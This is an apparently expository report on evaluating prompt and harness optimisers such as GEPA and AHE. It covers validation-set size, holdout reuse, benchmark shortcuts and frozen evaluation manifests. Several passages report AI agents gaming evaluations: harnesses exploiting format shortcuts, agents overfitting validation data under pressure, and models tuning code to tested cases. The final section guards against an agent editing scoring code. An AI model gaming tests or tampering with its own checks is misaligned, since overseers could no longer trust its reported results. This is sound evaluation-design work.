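| DSPy | 40 | 160 | 3,600 | 3.2 points |

GEPA learns by reading failures, so its developers recommend as many training examples as possible and a validation set that is "small but truly representative". They presumably suggest splitting small datasets in half because a fifth of 100 items is too few to compare prompts. DSPy's developers give advice for prompt optimisers in general and don't explain their figure. A likely reason is that a few examples are enough to write a decent prompt, but choosing among many candidates requires precise scores.

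The length of the search also limits how many feedback tickets it can use. Forty proposals with three tickets each use at most 120, so at least 30 of the company's 150 feedback tickets would go unread. Unless the company plans a longer search, those 30 would be more useful in the validation set.

GEPA's sample code takes the first 80 examples in file order for training and the rest for validation. Copying this split for a file sorted by category will leave some categories out of one of the sets.

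Very small validation sets can hide large differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), a panel of three agents judged whether evidence supports a claim, and a search similar to GEPA rewrote their prompts. Two of the rewritten versions each got 16 of 24 development items right, one more than the starting prompts. On 120 held-out items, one version got 71 right and the other 61, a difference of 8.3 percentage points, while the starting prompts got 64. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their development scores could easily have picked the one that did worse than the starting prompts.

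This gap is unlikely to be pure luck, although the two versions were the best and worst of seven and repeated runs of the starting prompts varied by about 3.3 points. Ji reports that the best version solved every item that any other version solved, so it solved all ten items on which the two differed. They differed on one item in 12. A random set of 24 items would contain none on which they differ about one time in eight, and a set of 50 about one time in 80.

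Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports a much larger failure. In five searches, GEPA tuned a prompt on 30 arithmetic problems. The tuned prompts averaged 34.0% on 50 test problems, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. Singh used a new implementation of GEPA, ran it for three rounds, and describes no separate validation set. With a representative validation set, GEPA's final step would almost certainly have returned the starting prompt.

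Singh blames overfitting to the 30 training problems, but an overfitted prompt should do well on the problems it was fitted to. In the only search Singh gives a figure for, training accuracy after the first round was only 36.7%, close to the final test score. Oddly, the starting prompt scored about 33% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems. Either the training problems were much harder or the two scores came from different scoring conditions. On a second benchmark, of logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the starting prompt. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of what tuning on 30 examples usually does.

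As a quick check before the search, the company can score the starting prompt on both the feedback and validation tickets. If its true accuracy is 80% on both, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 6.5 points. A gap of more than about 13 points probably means that the sets differ or the scoring code has a fault.

Small test sets have the same weakness as small validation sets. For example, *HarnessBank* (2026) calls a 5.1-point gain preliminary because the test had only 26 tasks.

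### Searching and reporting on the same tasks

Some harness experiments, such as Lee and colleagues' on programming tasks, have no split, so their reported scores come from the same tasks used in the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how informative such scores are, using three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes on a command line.

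Their first objection concerns the number of attempts. An optimiser that revises a harness over five rounds gives the agent five tries at every task, so a fair comparison should also allow five tries without the revisions. They compared four ways of spending that budget:

- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the starting harness.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the starting harness, but each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one.
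- *Harness evolution* revises one harness for all the tasks after each round. The optimiser was AHE, short for Agentic Harness Engineering.
- *Harness scaling* revises a separate harness for each task.

AHE normally includes an agent that searches for harnesses other people have tuned for the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched it off because it would bring in solutions fitted to the tasks they wanted to score.

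The table shows averages over the three models. In the first column, the methods had no access to the programs that check each task's result, so the agent had to judge its own work. In the second, they had access.

| Method | Without checks: final answer correct | With checks: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
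| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When Wang and colleagues counted single attempts, harness evolution raised the share of tasks solved by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. Five rounds of evolution solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once, but five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%, so most of the increase from 67.6% to 79.0% came from repeated attempts.

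Their second objection was that the data had not been split, so they divided the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the test, and ran harness evolution again. The test score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% before and after.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overfitting to the search tasks. A simpler reading is that the search found very little to transfer, since it gained only 2.1 points on the tasks it searched. The test was also small, with each model's score coming from 34 tasks run twice. A change of 1.2 or 1.4 points is therefore about one rollout, and the test could have missed a real gain of three or four points.

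Even with a clean split, a harness can score higher on held-out tasks only because it uses more computation. For example, a harness that makes the agent try everything three times will probably do better on new tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides gains into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder that may generalise, and finds that overfitting or extra computation explains a large share in many settings. If the winning ticket prompt makes the task model classify each ticket three times and take a vote, the company should compare it with a vote over three runs of the starting prompt.

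### Why other studies find held-out gains

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, and tested it on the other 450. The share of held-out tasks solved rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, while AHE reached 54.7% from the same starting point.

They credit much of this to what they call a generalisation gate, a set of instructions that forbids the optimiser from writing anything specific to one task. The ban covers task names, test names, private function names and code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. Every rule must state when it applies, and the optimiser must answer the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

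Adding the components one at a time gave these results:

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the gate | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's own complaints about the harness | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| With a step that merges separate edits | 66.0% | 60.4% |

In the third row, the agent's complaints raised the search score by 4 points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6. Without the 450 held-out tasks, this would have looked like progress. The gate appears to help, but no one ran the same loop without it, and AHE differs in other ways too.

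Zhang and colleagues split the benchmark's 500 tasks at random. The tasks come from 12 repositories, but 231 are from the web framework Django. A random split would put about 23 Django issues in the 50 search tasks and about 208 in the held-out set, so the 60.4% score mostly measures performance on new issues in familiar projects. The ban on project-specific names makes this less of a worry, but a split by repository would have directly tested transfer to unfamiliar projects.

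*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more optimisers, with 16 searches that combine four optimisers (including AHE and GEPA), two harnesses and two benchmarks. The benchmarks are a set of 97 banking tasks and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 tasks. Each search used 50 tasks for training and 19 or 20 for validation, leaving 27 banking tasks and 20 terminal tasks for the test. The final agents attempted every task eight times.

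The average success rate on test tasks rose in 10 of the 16 searches. That could be chance, since 16 fair coin tosses give at least 10 heads 23% of the time. The published figures show how much the test tasks contributed to the gain on the whole benchmark. Rescaled to the test tasks alone, the average gain was about 1.6 points. AHE improved the test score in all four of its searches, but GEPA did so in only one.

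Since AHE appears in all three studies, it allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Benchmark | Test tasks | Rounds | AHE's held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 34 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 450 | 20 | 3.1 |
| *Beneath the Surface* | Terminal-Bench 2 | 20 | 20 | about 2.7 and 8.0 |
| *Beneath the Surface* | Banking | 27 | 20 | about 4.3 and 5.4 |

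These results conflict less than the studies' conclusions do. A test with 34 tasks could easily miss a 3-point gain. Search length probably matters too. In *Beneath the Surface*, the winning AHE harnesses on Terminal-Bench came from rounds 18 and 20, long after the five-round search would have ended. But search length can't be the whole explanation, because one of the banking winners came from round 2.

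Room for improvement is another likely factor. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. They found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, where revising the harness separately for each game raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. That experiment used the same games for searching and scoring, so the result measures adaptation to each game, not transfer. For the tickets, the difference between the two benchmarks suggests that a starting prompt with obvious gaps has more to gain than one that staff have already refined.

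The gains in *Beneath the Surface* did not reliably extend to other benchmarks. On a different benchmark of the same general kind, the average success rate rose for seven of the 16 winners and fell for the other nine, with an average change of about −0.1 points.

### Shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares

A held-out split exposes rules that work only for particular items, but not rules that work for every item in the benchmark and fail elsewhere. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. To answer correctly, an agent often has to know whether a table is in thousands or millions of dollars. In this collection, 95.2% of unit statements come immediately before a table. A harness that looks for units only on the line before a table will therefore do well on any split of the questions, but fail on documents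 that put units in a footnote.

Zhu and colleagues look for such shortcuts by changing how the benchmark presents its tasks while keeping the questions, evidence and answers the same. They then measure the gain again. If a tuned harness beats the starting one by 8 points on the original benchmark and by 3 on the altered version, its gain has fallen by 5 points. Both harnesses have to run on both versions, because the change may also affect the starting harness's score.

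Their method, CHASE, builds this test into the search. After the optimiser edits the harness, a second agent, called the challenger, proposes a change in presentation that should reduce the gain. Code checks that the tasks and answers are unchanged, and fresh tasks are used to confirm the loss. From then on, the optimiser must find harnesses that keep their gain under that change, within a set tolerance.

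On OfficeQA, the first tuned harness beat the starting one by 8.2 points on 49 search questions. The challenger then changed the format of the search results, and the tuned harness scored 5.1 points lower than the starting one. The optimiser had already used these 49 questions as feedback, so the reversal is worth investigating but doesn't measure performance on new questions.

The clearest evidence comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts. They compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, an optimiser that accepts edits only if they pass held-out validation. The table shows gains over the starting harness on 208 held-out tasks.

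| Optimiser | Gain with the shortcuts | Gain without them |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessEvolve | 11.7 points | 3.0 points |
| CHASE | 5.3 points | 23.1 points |

HarnessEvolve lost 8.7 points of its gain (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.9). An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this loss and would have ranked HarnessEvolve above CHASE. Because the shortcuts were planted, the experiment can't show how common such shortcuts are in real benchmarks.

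The evidence from real tasks is more limited. On 21 held-out programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, changing the format of issues and the order of fields in tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points. With five runs per task, that is a difference of five runs out of 105. CHASE's gain fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 points, but its search had already selected for harnesses that could withstand this change.

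Zhu and colleagues also tried the Harness Compass method on OfficeQA, using their own implementation of its gate. It scored 64.0% on 76 held-out questions, compared with 68.0% for the starting harness. Each score has a margin of error of around 9 points, so the method may not have done any harm, but its large gain on SWE-bench did not carry over.

The ticket data could easily contain a shortcut of this kind. Suppose the company exported its 400 tickets after staff had answered them, so each file includes the first reply, signed by "Dana, Billing" or "Lee, Technical Support". The optimiser could write a rule about signatures that works on all three sets. The rule would be useless after launch because new tickets have no reply yet.

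Staff can catch this problem before the search by comparing an exported ticket with a newly arrived one and removing anything from the export that the new ticket lacks. To find less obvious shortcuts, they can make a second copy of the validation tickets with the fields reordered, the subject line merged into the message and the standard headers removed, then run the starting and winning prompts on both copies. If the winning prompt's lead shrinks from 12 points to 3, someone should look for the rule in it that depends on the format. With only 50 tickets, a smaller drop could be noise.

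Data from another source is a broader check. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) describes three levels of evaluation: the items used in the search, unseen items from the same dataset, and datasets from other sources. The company's closest equivalent to the third level is a batch of live tickets that arrive after the search ends and that staff label without seeing the prompt's answers.

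## Limiting what repeated validation scores reveal

Each validation score influences which prompt the ticket search tries next, so the search comes to favour prompts that suit the 50 validation tickets, even though the optimiser never reads those tickets. The effect builds up over the 21 prompts that GEPA scores. This *adaptive reuse* makes the validation scores a less reliable measure of how well a prompt will handle new tickets.

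In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that shows how much someone can learn about hidden labels from scores alone. Suppose there were only two ticket categories, and someone submitted 100 lists of random guesses for the 50 tickets and saw only each list's score. They could discard the lists that scored below 50% and take the majority vote of the rest on each ticket. By calculation, the result would match more than 75% of the 50 labels, but it would still be right only half the time on any other tickets. An optimiser does a milder version of this when it keeps and builds on wording from candidates that scored well.

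A large validation set can also become unreliable if a search reuses it enough times. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 items with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled them at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the items into equal training and holdout sets, picked attributes that correlated with the label in both, and built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the holdout set.

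### How wrong a reused score can be

Two standard results bound how far a validation score can differ from true performance. The bound depends on how much information the search has gained from the validation set.

Suppose one prompt is chosen before anyone draws the validation tickets, and the n tickets are independent random draws from those the company will receive. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the prompt's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With 50 tickets and ε = 0.2 (20 points), this bound is 3.7%.

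Now take M prompts, all chosen in advance. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any of the M scores is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2M exp(−2nε²). Let δ be the failure probability the company will accept, such as 5%. Setting 2M exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

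With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the M scores is off by more than ε.

In a real search, the optimiser writes each prompt after seeing how earlier ones did, so the prompts aren't fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues deal with this by counting possible outcomes. If everything else is held constant, including the feedback tickets and the random numbers behind the models' outputs, the replies from the validation set determine the final prompt. Two yes-or-no replies have four possible combinations, so they lead to at most four final prompts, which someone could in principle have listed before drawing the validation tickets. The formula still holds if M is the number of possible combinations. This is called a *description-length bound* because log₂ M bits are enough to describe which combination occurred.

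The table applies the formula to a search in which 20 candidates and the starting prompt reach validation, with δ = 5%.

| What the search learns from the validation set | M with 50 tickets | Limit, 50 tickets | Limit, 5,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of one prompt chosen in advance | 1 | 19 points | 1.9 points |
| The best of 20 prompts, all written in advance | 20 | 26 | 2.6 |
| A yes-or-no reply for each of 20 candidates | 2²⁰ | 42 | 4.2 |
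| 21 scores, rounded to the nearest 10 points | 11²¹ | 74 | 7.4 |
| 21 exact scores | 51²¹ | 93 | 14 |
| The result on every ticket for all 21 prompts | 2¹⁰⁵⁰ | none | none |

GEPA belongs in the last row because it uses each candidate's result on every validation ticket to choose parents. A larger validation set doesn't provide a guarantee here, because each extra ticket adds another 21 results for the search to use.

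The formula also assumes independent tickets, but the 50 validation tickets come from only 20 customers. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026), which applies the same theory to building prompts, gives a correction for items that come in groups. If a prompt tends to get all of a customer's tickets right or all of them wrong, the correction treats the 50 tickets as about 19 independent ones.

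### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, a validation set that gives away very little unless something is wrong. Their main version, Thresholdout, would work like this for the tickets:

1. Choose a threshold, say 4 points, and a budget for how many times the validation score may come out. Add a little random noise to the threshold.
2. Score the candidate on both the feedback set and the validation set.
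3. If the two scores differ by no more than the threshold, give or take some fresh noise, return the feedback score.
4. Otherwise, return the validation score with noise added, take one off the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose a candidate gets 88% on the feedback tickets and 86% on the validation tickets. The search receives 88%, which reveals only that the two scores are close. Another candidate has memorised labels and gets 100% on the feedback tickets but 82% on the validation tickets. The search then receives a score such as 83%, and the budget falls by one.

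The noise makes the replies *differentially private*, which means that swapping one validation ticket for another would barely change the probability of any reply. Because no single ticket has a noticeable effect on the replies, a search can hardly tune itself to individual tickets. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the validation set, as long as few candidates overfit. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their random-label experiment with Thresholdout, the false 63% disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, and the method still found a good classifier.

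They used less noise than their proof requires, and a small team would have to do the same. Under their theorem, keeping all 20 replies within 10 points of the truth (with δ = 5%) would take over 1.1 million validation tickets, even if no candidate overfits.

Thresholdout is also a poor rule of thumb at this scale. The difference between the feedback and validation scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance alone would push it past a 4-point threshold more than half the time. A 13-point threshold would avoid most false alarms but catch only gross overfitting. The method also requires every candidate's score on the whole feedback set, which GEPA doesn't otherwise compute. Computing these scores would add 3,000 rollouts for 20 candidates.

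### The Ladder

A second method in the same paper, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions and limits how many answers can be yes, which makes M much smaller. Twenty unrestricted answers have about a million possible combinations, but only 1,351 of those contain three or fewer yeses.

Blum and Hardt built on this idea for machine-learning competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where teams submit predictions many times and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Their Ladder has one setting, a step size:

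1. Score the new submission.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose the step is 5 points and five prompts in a row score 80%, 84%, 86%, 90% and 92%. The Ladder returns 80%, 80%, 85%, 85% and 90%. The second and fourth prompts don't change the published best because they exceed it by only 4 and 5 points, and the Ladder requires an improvement of more than 5.

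With a 5-point step, the published score can rise only about 20 times, no matter how many prompts the team submits. The whole history can then be described by listing when the score rose and what each new score was. Blum and Hardt count these histories and apply the same union bound. For k submissions, the worst-case error grows in proportion to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 20 to 40 submissions on 50 tickets raises (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) by about 3% and √(k/n) by 41%.

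Rounding alone doesn't give this protection. In theory, the voting attack still works if scores are rounded no more coarsely than 1/√n. For 50 tickets, 1/√n is about 14 points, so rounding to the nearest 10 would not stop the attack. The Ladder's protection comes mostly from step 3, which gives the same reply for a slightly better prompt as for a much worse one.

Because a good step size is hard to guess, Blum and Hardt offer a version without one. It compares the two prompts item by item and requires the improvement to exceed one standard error. A new prompt that fixes six tickets and breaks two gains 8 points with a standard error of 5.6, so the Ladder publishes its score. One that fixes five and breaks three gains 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the old score stays. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it ignores how many times the team has already tried.

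They ran the voting attack against an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder, using 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon overstated the result badly, while the Ladder's error stayed close to what chance alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top 10. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it was needed there.

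### One bit per candidate

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) give the agent a single bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating only whether it beat the best so far. The team sets limits on the number of attempts and the number of improvements beforehand, and the search stops when it reaches either limit.

The limits were 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat, so the other six fall among the remaining 49. That leaves about 14 million possible histories, compared with more than a quadrillion if any of the 50 attempts could count as an improvement. With 5,000 validation items and an overall δ of 5%, the formula limits the error to 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

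The agents, which ran on Claude Opus, tuned training scripts for machine-learning models rather than prompts. The eight datasets covered tables, images, text and preference data, and their validation sets had at least 5,000 items. On all eight, agents that received one bit did as well as or slightly better than agents that received full scores, as measured on separate held-out data. Bertran and colleagues suggest that "better" or "not better" is enough feedback because the agents mostly choose between strategies that differ a lot.

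A second experiment tested how much of the validation set ends up in the result. One agent searched with full scores. A second agent summarised the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty summary, fresh agents only did about as well as the first agent's first attempt. A 32-token strategy can't contain much detail about thousands of validation items, so its score probably reflects real quality. The formula guarantees less than this suggests, since for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and n = 5,000 it only limits the error of a 32-token strategy to about 20 points.

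Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation accuracy above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to match any of those 38 results, and fell short at six of the other 64. But the original agents could read the validation items and labels, and typically trained on them. Several of the validation sets were also much smaller than before, one with only 200 images. The overfitting is therefore evidence about feedback leakage under pressure, but weak evidence about what would happen if agents saw only scores.

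The guarantee for one-bit replies weakens quickly as the set shrinks. Cutting the set from 5,000 items to 50 divides n by 100 and so multiplies the limits by 10, to about 24 points at the first improvement and 47 at the seventh. Bertran and colleagues also give a sharper formula for right-or-wrong scores, but it hardly helps here. If the prompt at the seventh improvement gets 90% of the 50 tickets right, the formula guarantees only that its true accuracy is above about 46%.

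Stricter budgets don't lower the error limit enough either. With 20 attempts and three improvements, the limit at the third improvement is still 32 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 2,000 validation tickets. Even for a single prompt that nobody tuned, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 19 points on 50 tickets.

Gallego (2026) proves in *Gaming Without an Attacker* that even one-bit, yes-or-no comparisons can inflate a score if candidates can behave differently on different groups of items. Suppose tickets are equally likely to arrive in any month, and a prompt can be made to succeed on some months' tickets and fail on others'. Six comparisons, each between two different months, reveal which month in each pair happens to have more tickets in the validation set. A prompt that succeeds only on tickets from those six months will score about 64% on the 50 validation tickets,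 even though its true accuracy is 50%.

A prompt with many narrow conditions can drift towards this, even though no sensible optimiser would do it deliberately. In Gallego's experiments, language models wrote programs for graphics chips without being asked to cheat. Of 53 programs that ran faster in the tested configurations, 16 showed no real gain in a new one, mostly because the models had tuned them to the tested cases. The searches used detailed results for each configuration, so they don't show how much damage one-bit replies do in practice.

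### Why large benchmarks hold up better

The theory allows far more overfitting than researchers have found in large benchmarks. Bertran and colleagues recount that Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that the field had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In the one-bit experiments, the gap between validation and held-out accuracy was at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

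The problem is much worse with small validation sets. Besides GEPA, Hu and Tang studied simpler loops in which a small model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the best version so far. In a study whose design they fixed in advance, the final validation score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Averaged over the later rounds, the reused score had become inflated since the start by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. The company's 50 tickets are closest to the 64-item case.

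Benchmark size reconciles these findings. The large benchmarks have thousands of items, so even a search that picks up some of their quirks can't gain much from them. Actual errors were well below the worst case in both settings, so the formula poorly predicts how far off a score will be. It is more useful for comparing options, such as one-bit replies and exact scores.

Luck makes up a small part of the reported gain when a search moves from a bad strategy to a good one, but the larger part when the starting prompt is already good. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best program with 16 validation items. The reported gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

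This is also a reason to doubt that one bit of feedback would work as well for the tickets as it did for training scripts. Late in a prompt search, two candidates may differ on only five of the 50 tickets, so the one reported as better will often just have been luckier. An exact score is also affected by luck, but it shows when the lead is only one ticket.

A guarantee can still be useful with few items if the search is simple enough. Li and Long chose among 64 fixed recipes for picking the examples that go into a Banking77 prompt. Their rule draws a recipe at random, favouring those with better scores. In over 99% of trials, 64 validation queries for one model and 128 for another were enough to guarantee a lower error rate than a prompt without examples. A fixed list gives the search far fewer possible outcomes than an optimiser that keeps writing new prompts, and the recipe only had to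 beat a prompt without examples.

### Settings for the ticket search

Labelling more validation tickets would help the company more than any of these mechanisms would. If it can't label more, it can still limit how much information the search gets from the 50 it has.

The optimiser should get one bit for each candidate, showing whether that candidate beat the best so far. It loses little, because it learns what to fix from the comments on the feedback tickets, which it still sees in full. If the team wants the optimiser to see numbers, the Ladder's published score is a better choice than rounding every score. Either restriction works only if access controls keep the optimiser from opening the validation file.

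Results on individual validation tickets should stay out of the search. This conflicts with how GEPA chooses parents. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, GEPA's method did considerably better than always building on the current best prompt. A possible compromise is to choose parents by their results on 50 of the feedback tickets and use the validation set only for the one-bit comparison with the current best. This would add about 1,050 rollouts to the original 1,290. The approach appears to be untested, and the search may come to favour prompts that fit those 50 tickets, but the validation set would then be more likely to reveal this.

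The company should also set a query budget before the search, for example 20 candidates and five improvements. Choosing the budget after seeing the results would invalidate the bound. Testing each candidate on a few feedback tickets first, as GEPA does, saves the budget for promising candidates.

The budget belongs to the validation set and is shared across optimisation runs. If someone uses Monday's validation results to adjust Tuesday's run, both runs draw on the same budget. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows a similar effect for competitors with several accounts. The number of items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so three runs that share a set would need about three times as many tickets.

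In one setting, with three runs, Hu and Tang found that drawing a fresh validation set for every round did not improve the final prompt. A possible reason, based on their model, is that when most new candidates are slightly worse than the current prompt, a fresh set gives each of them a new chance to look better by luck. The search can then accept a worse prompt round after round, measuring a gain each time. Reusing one set partly prevents this, because a prompt that scored well on it by luck is hard to beat on the same items.

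Replacing the validation set between searches therefore makes more sense. The company should do so when the budget has run out, when staff have changed the comments or the starting prompt because of validation results, or when a new search starts from the prompt that won the last one. The new tickets should come from customers who have no tickets in any of the three current sets.

Before replacing the validation set, the company can score the starting prompt and the current best prompt on the new tickets to check how much repeated use of the old set has inflated the measured gain. With 50 new tickets, this takes 100 rollouts. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 validation items, a similar check on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is too large to confirm a gain of 3 or 4 points, but the check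 would usually reveal a 12-point gain that was mostly inflation. The company can then move the old validation tickets into the feedback set, where the optimiser can read them.

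## Freezing the evaluation and keeping the agent out of it

Two prompts' scores are comparable only if nothing else that affects the scores has changed. If staff corrected two of the 50 validation tickets' labels after scoring candidate 9, the correction alone could give candidate 14 a lead of up to 4 points. The company therefore has to freeze everything in the evaluation except the prompt before the search starts, and make sure that the agent can neither edit the frozen parts nor read the held-out tickets.

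### What has to stay the same

The obvious parts to freeze are the tickets, labels and scoring code. If one version of the code accepts "Billing." with a full stop and the next marks it wrong, the difference in scores could be mistaken for a change in the prompt's accuracy.

Models are harder to freeze because providers replace them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judge models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The newer version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, so its top 30% was close to arbitrary. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments would probably not have noticed the problem.

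Rewording the judge prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores for version 3.2 and made no difference for 3.1. A team therefore has to freeze the judge's version and its prompt together. The spread didn't collapse when the same two versions scored code reviews, so a judge that works on one task can fail on another.

A fixed correction cannot compensate for changing the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it studied in essay scoring altered how severely the judge marked, in no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet's agreement with human grades rose from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

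In the ticket search, code does the scoring and a judge only writes the comments. A new judge version wouldn't affect the scoring, but it would change the comments the optimiser reads, so two runs with different judges would not be repeats of the same procedure.

The software around the model also affects scores. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for a better harness for legal work. One model, Nemotron, at first scored about 1 out of 100 because the connecting code did not retry after a server error on the first turn. If the retry rule changed halfway through a prompt search, later prompts could look better only because fewer requests failed.

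### A manifest for the ticket search

A manifest is a file that lists every frozen part. For each file, it records a *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits even one character. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Part | Manifest entry |
|---|---|
| Tickets and labels | Feedback: 150 tickets, `9c41e7`; validation: 50, `27ab03`; test: 200, `e5d810` |
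| Assignment of customers to sets | 160 customers, `b07f92` |
| Scoring code | `41d6ce` |
| Task model | Exact dated version, never "latest" |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0 (the least random setting), at most 20 output tokens |
| Judge for comments | Exact dated version; judge prompt, `f3306b` |
| Tools and environment | Software snapshot, `6ad95c`; no tools; three retries after a server error |
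| Starting prompt | `c8127e` |
| Rules of the search | One-bit replies, 20 candidates, five improvements, `05be4f` |

Before every evaluation, the scoring program recalculates the hashes of the files it uses and stops if any hash doesn't match the manifest. It also attaches the manifest's hash to each score, so anyone comparing two scores can check that they came from the same evaluation. The master copy has to be somewhere the agent can't write to, because otherwise an agent that edited the scoring code could update the hash as well.

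When a frozen part has to change, for instance because a label is plainly wrong, staff issue a new version of the manifest and rescore the starting prompt and every candidate still in use. Correcting a label requires no new rollouts if the scoring program saved the task model's answers. Changing the task model requires new rollouts because the saved answers came from the old model.

Stored scores can also go out of date when the scoring formula changes. Hugging Face's search scored each harness by the share of grading criteria it met, with a bonus for tasks completed in full and a small penalty for tokens used. At one point, the search compared a new harness's score with the leader's stored score, which had been calculated with a different token penalty. Suppose the leader meets 80% of the criteria, the challenger meets 78%, and both use 2 million tokens per task. If the penalty drops from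 2 points per million tokens to half a point, the leader's stored score is 76 and the challenger's new score is 77, so the worse harness wins. The team fixed the problem by recalculating the leader's score at every comparison.

### When a provider changes or retires a model

If the provider retires the task model's version, the company should run both the starting prompt and the new candidate on the replacement. Suppose the starting prompt scored 80% on the retired version and the candidate scores 86% on the replacement. The gain appears to be 6 points, but if the starting prompt would score 85% on the replacement, the candidate has added only 1 point.

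A tuned prompt may also lose its advantage on another model. Hugging Face tuned a harness for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then ran an intermediate version unchanged on other models. That version raised the held-out score by 14.4 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the same family, but by only 0.4 on Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nemotron's average combined a gain from code that repaired its tool calls with a loss from prompt instructions written for DeepSeek.

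Rescoring the starting prompt and the current best in the middle of a search takes 100 validation rollouts. If the search chooses parents by their results on 50 feedback tickets, it also has to rerun those tickets, which takes 50 rollouts per parent. When the provider announces a retirement date, it is simpler to finish the search and the final test before then.

Replacing a judge doesn't require new rollouts, since the new judge can grade both prompts' saved answers. Before relying on it, a team should check it on answers that people have already graded. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 such checks, with three possible responses to the results. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the team can convert the old scores. If it ranks the answers differently, the team has to rescore them. If it gives almost everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. For two prompts,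 rescoring takes so little work that converting old scores is rarely worthwhile.

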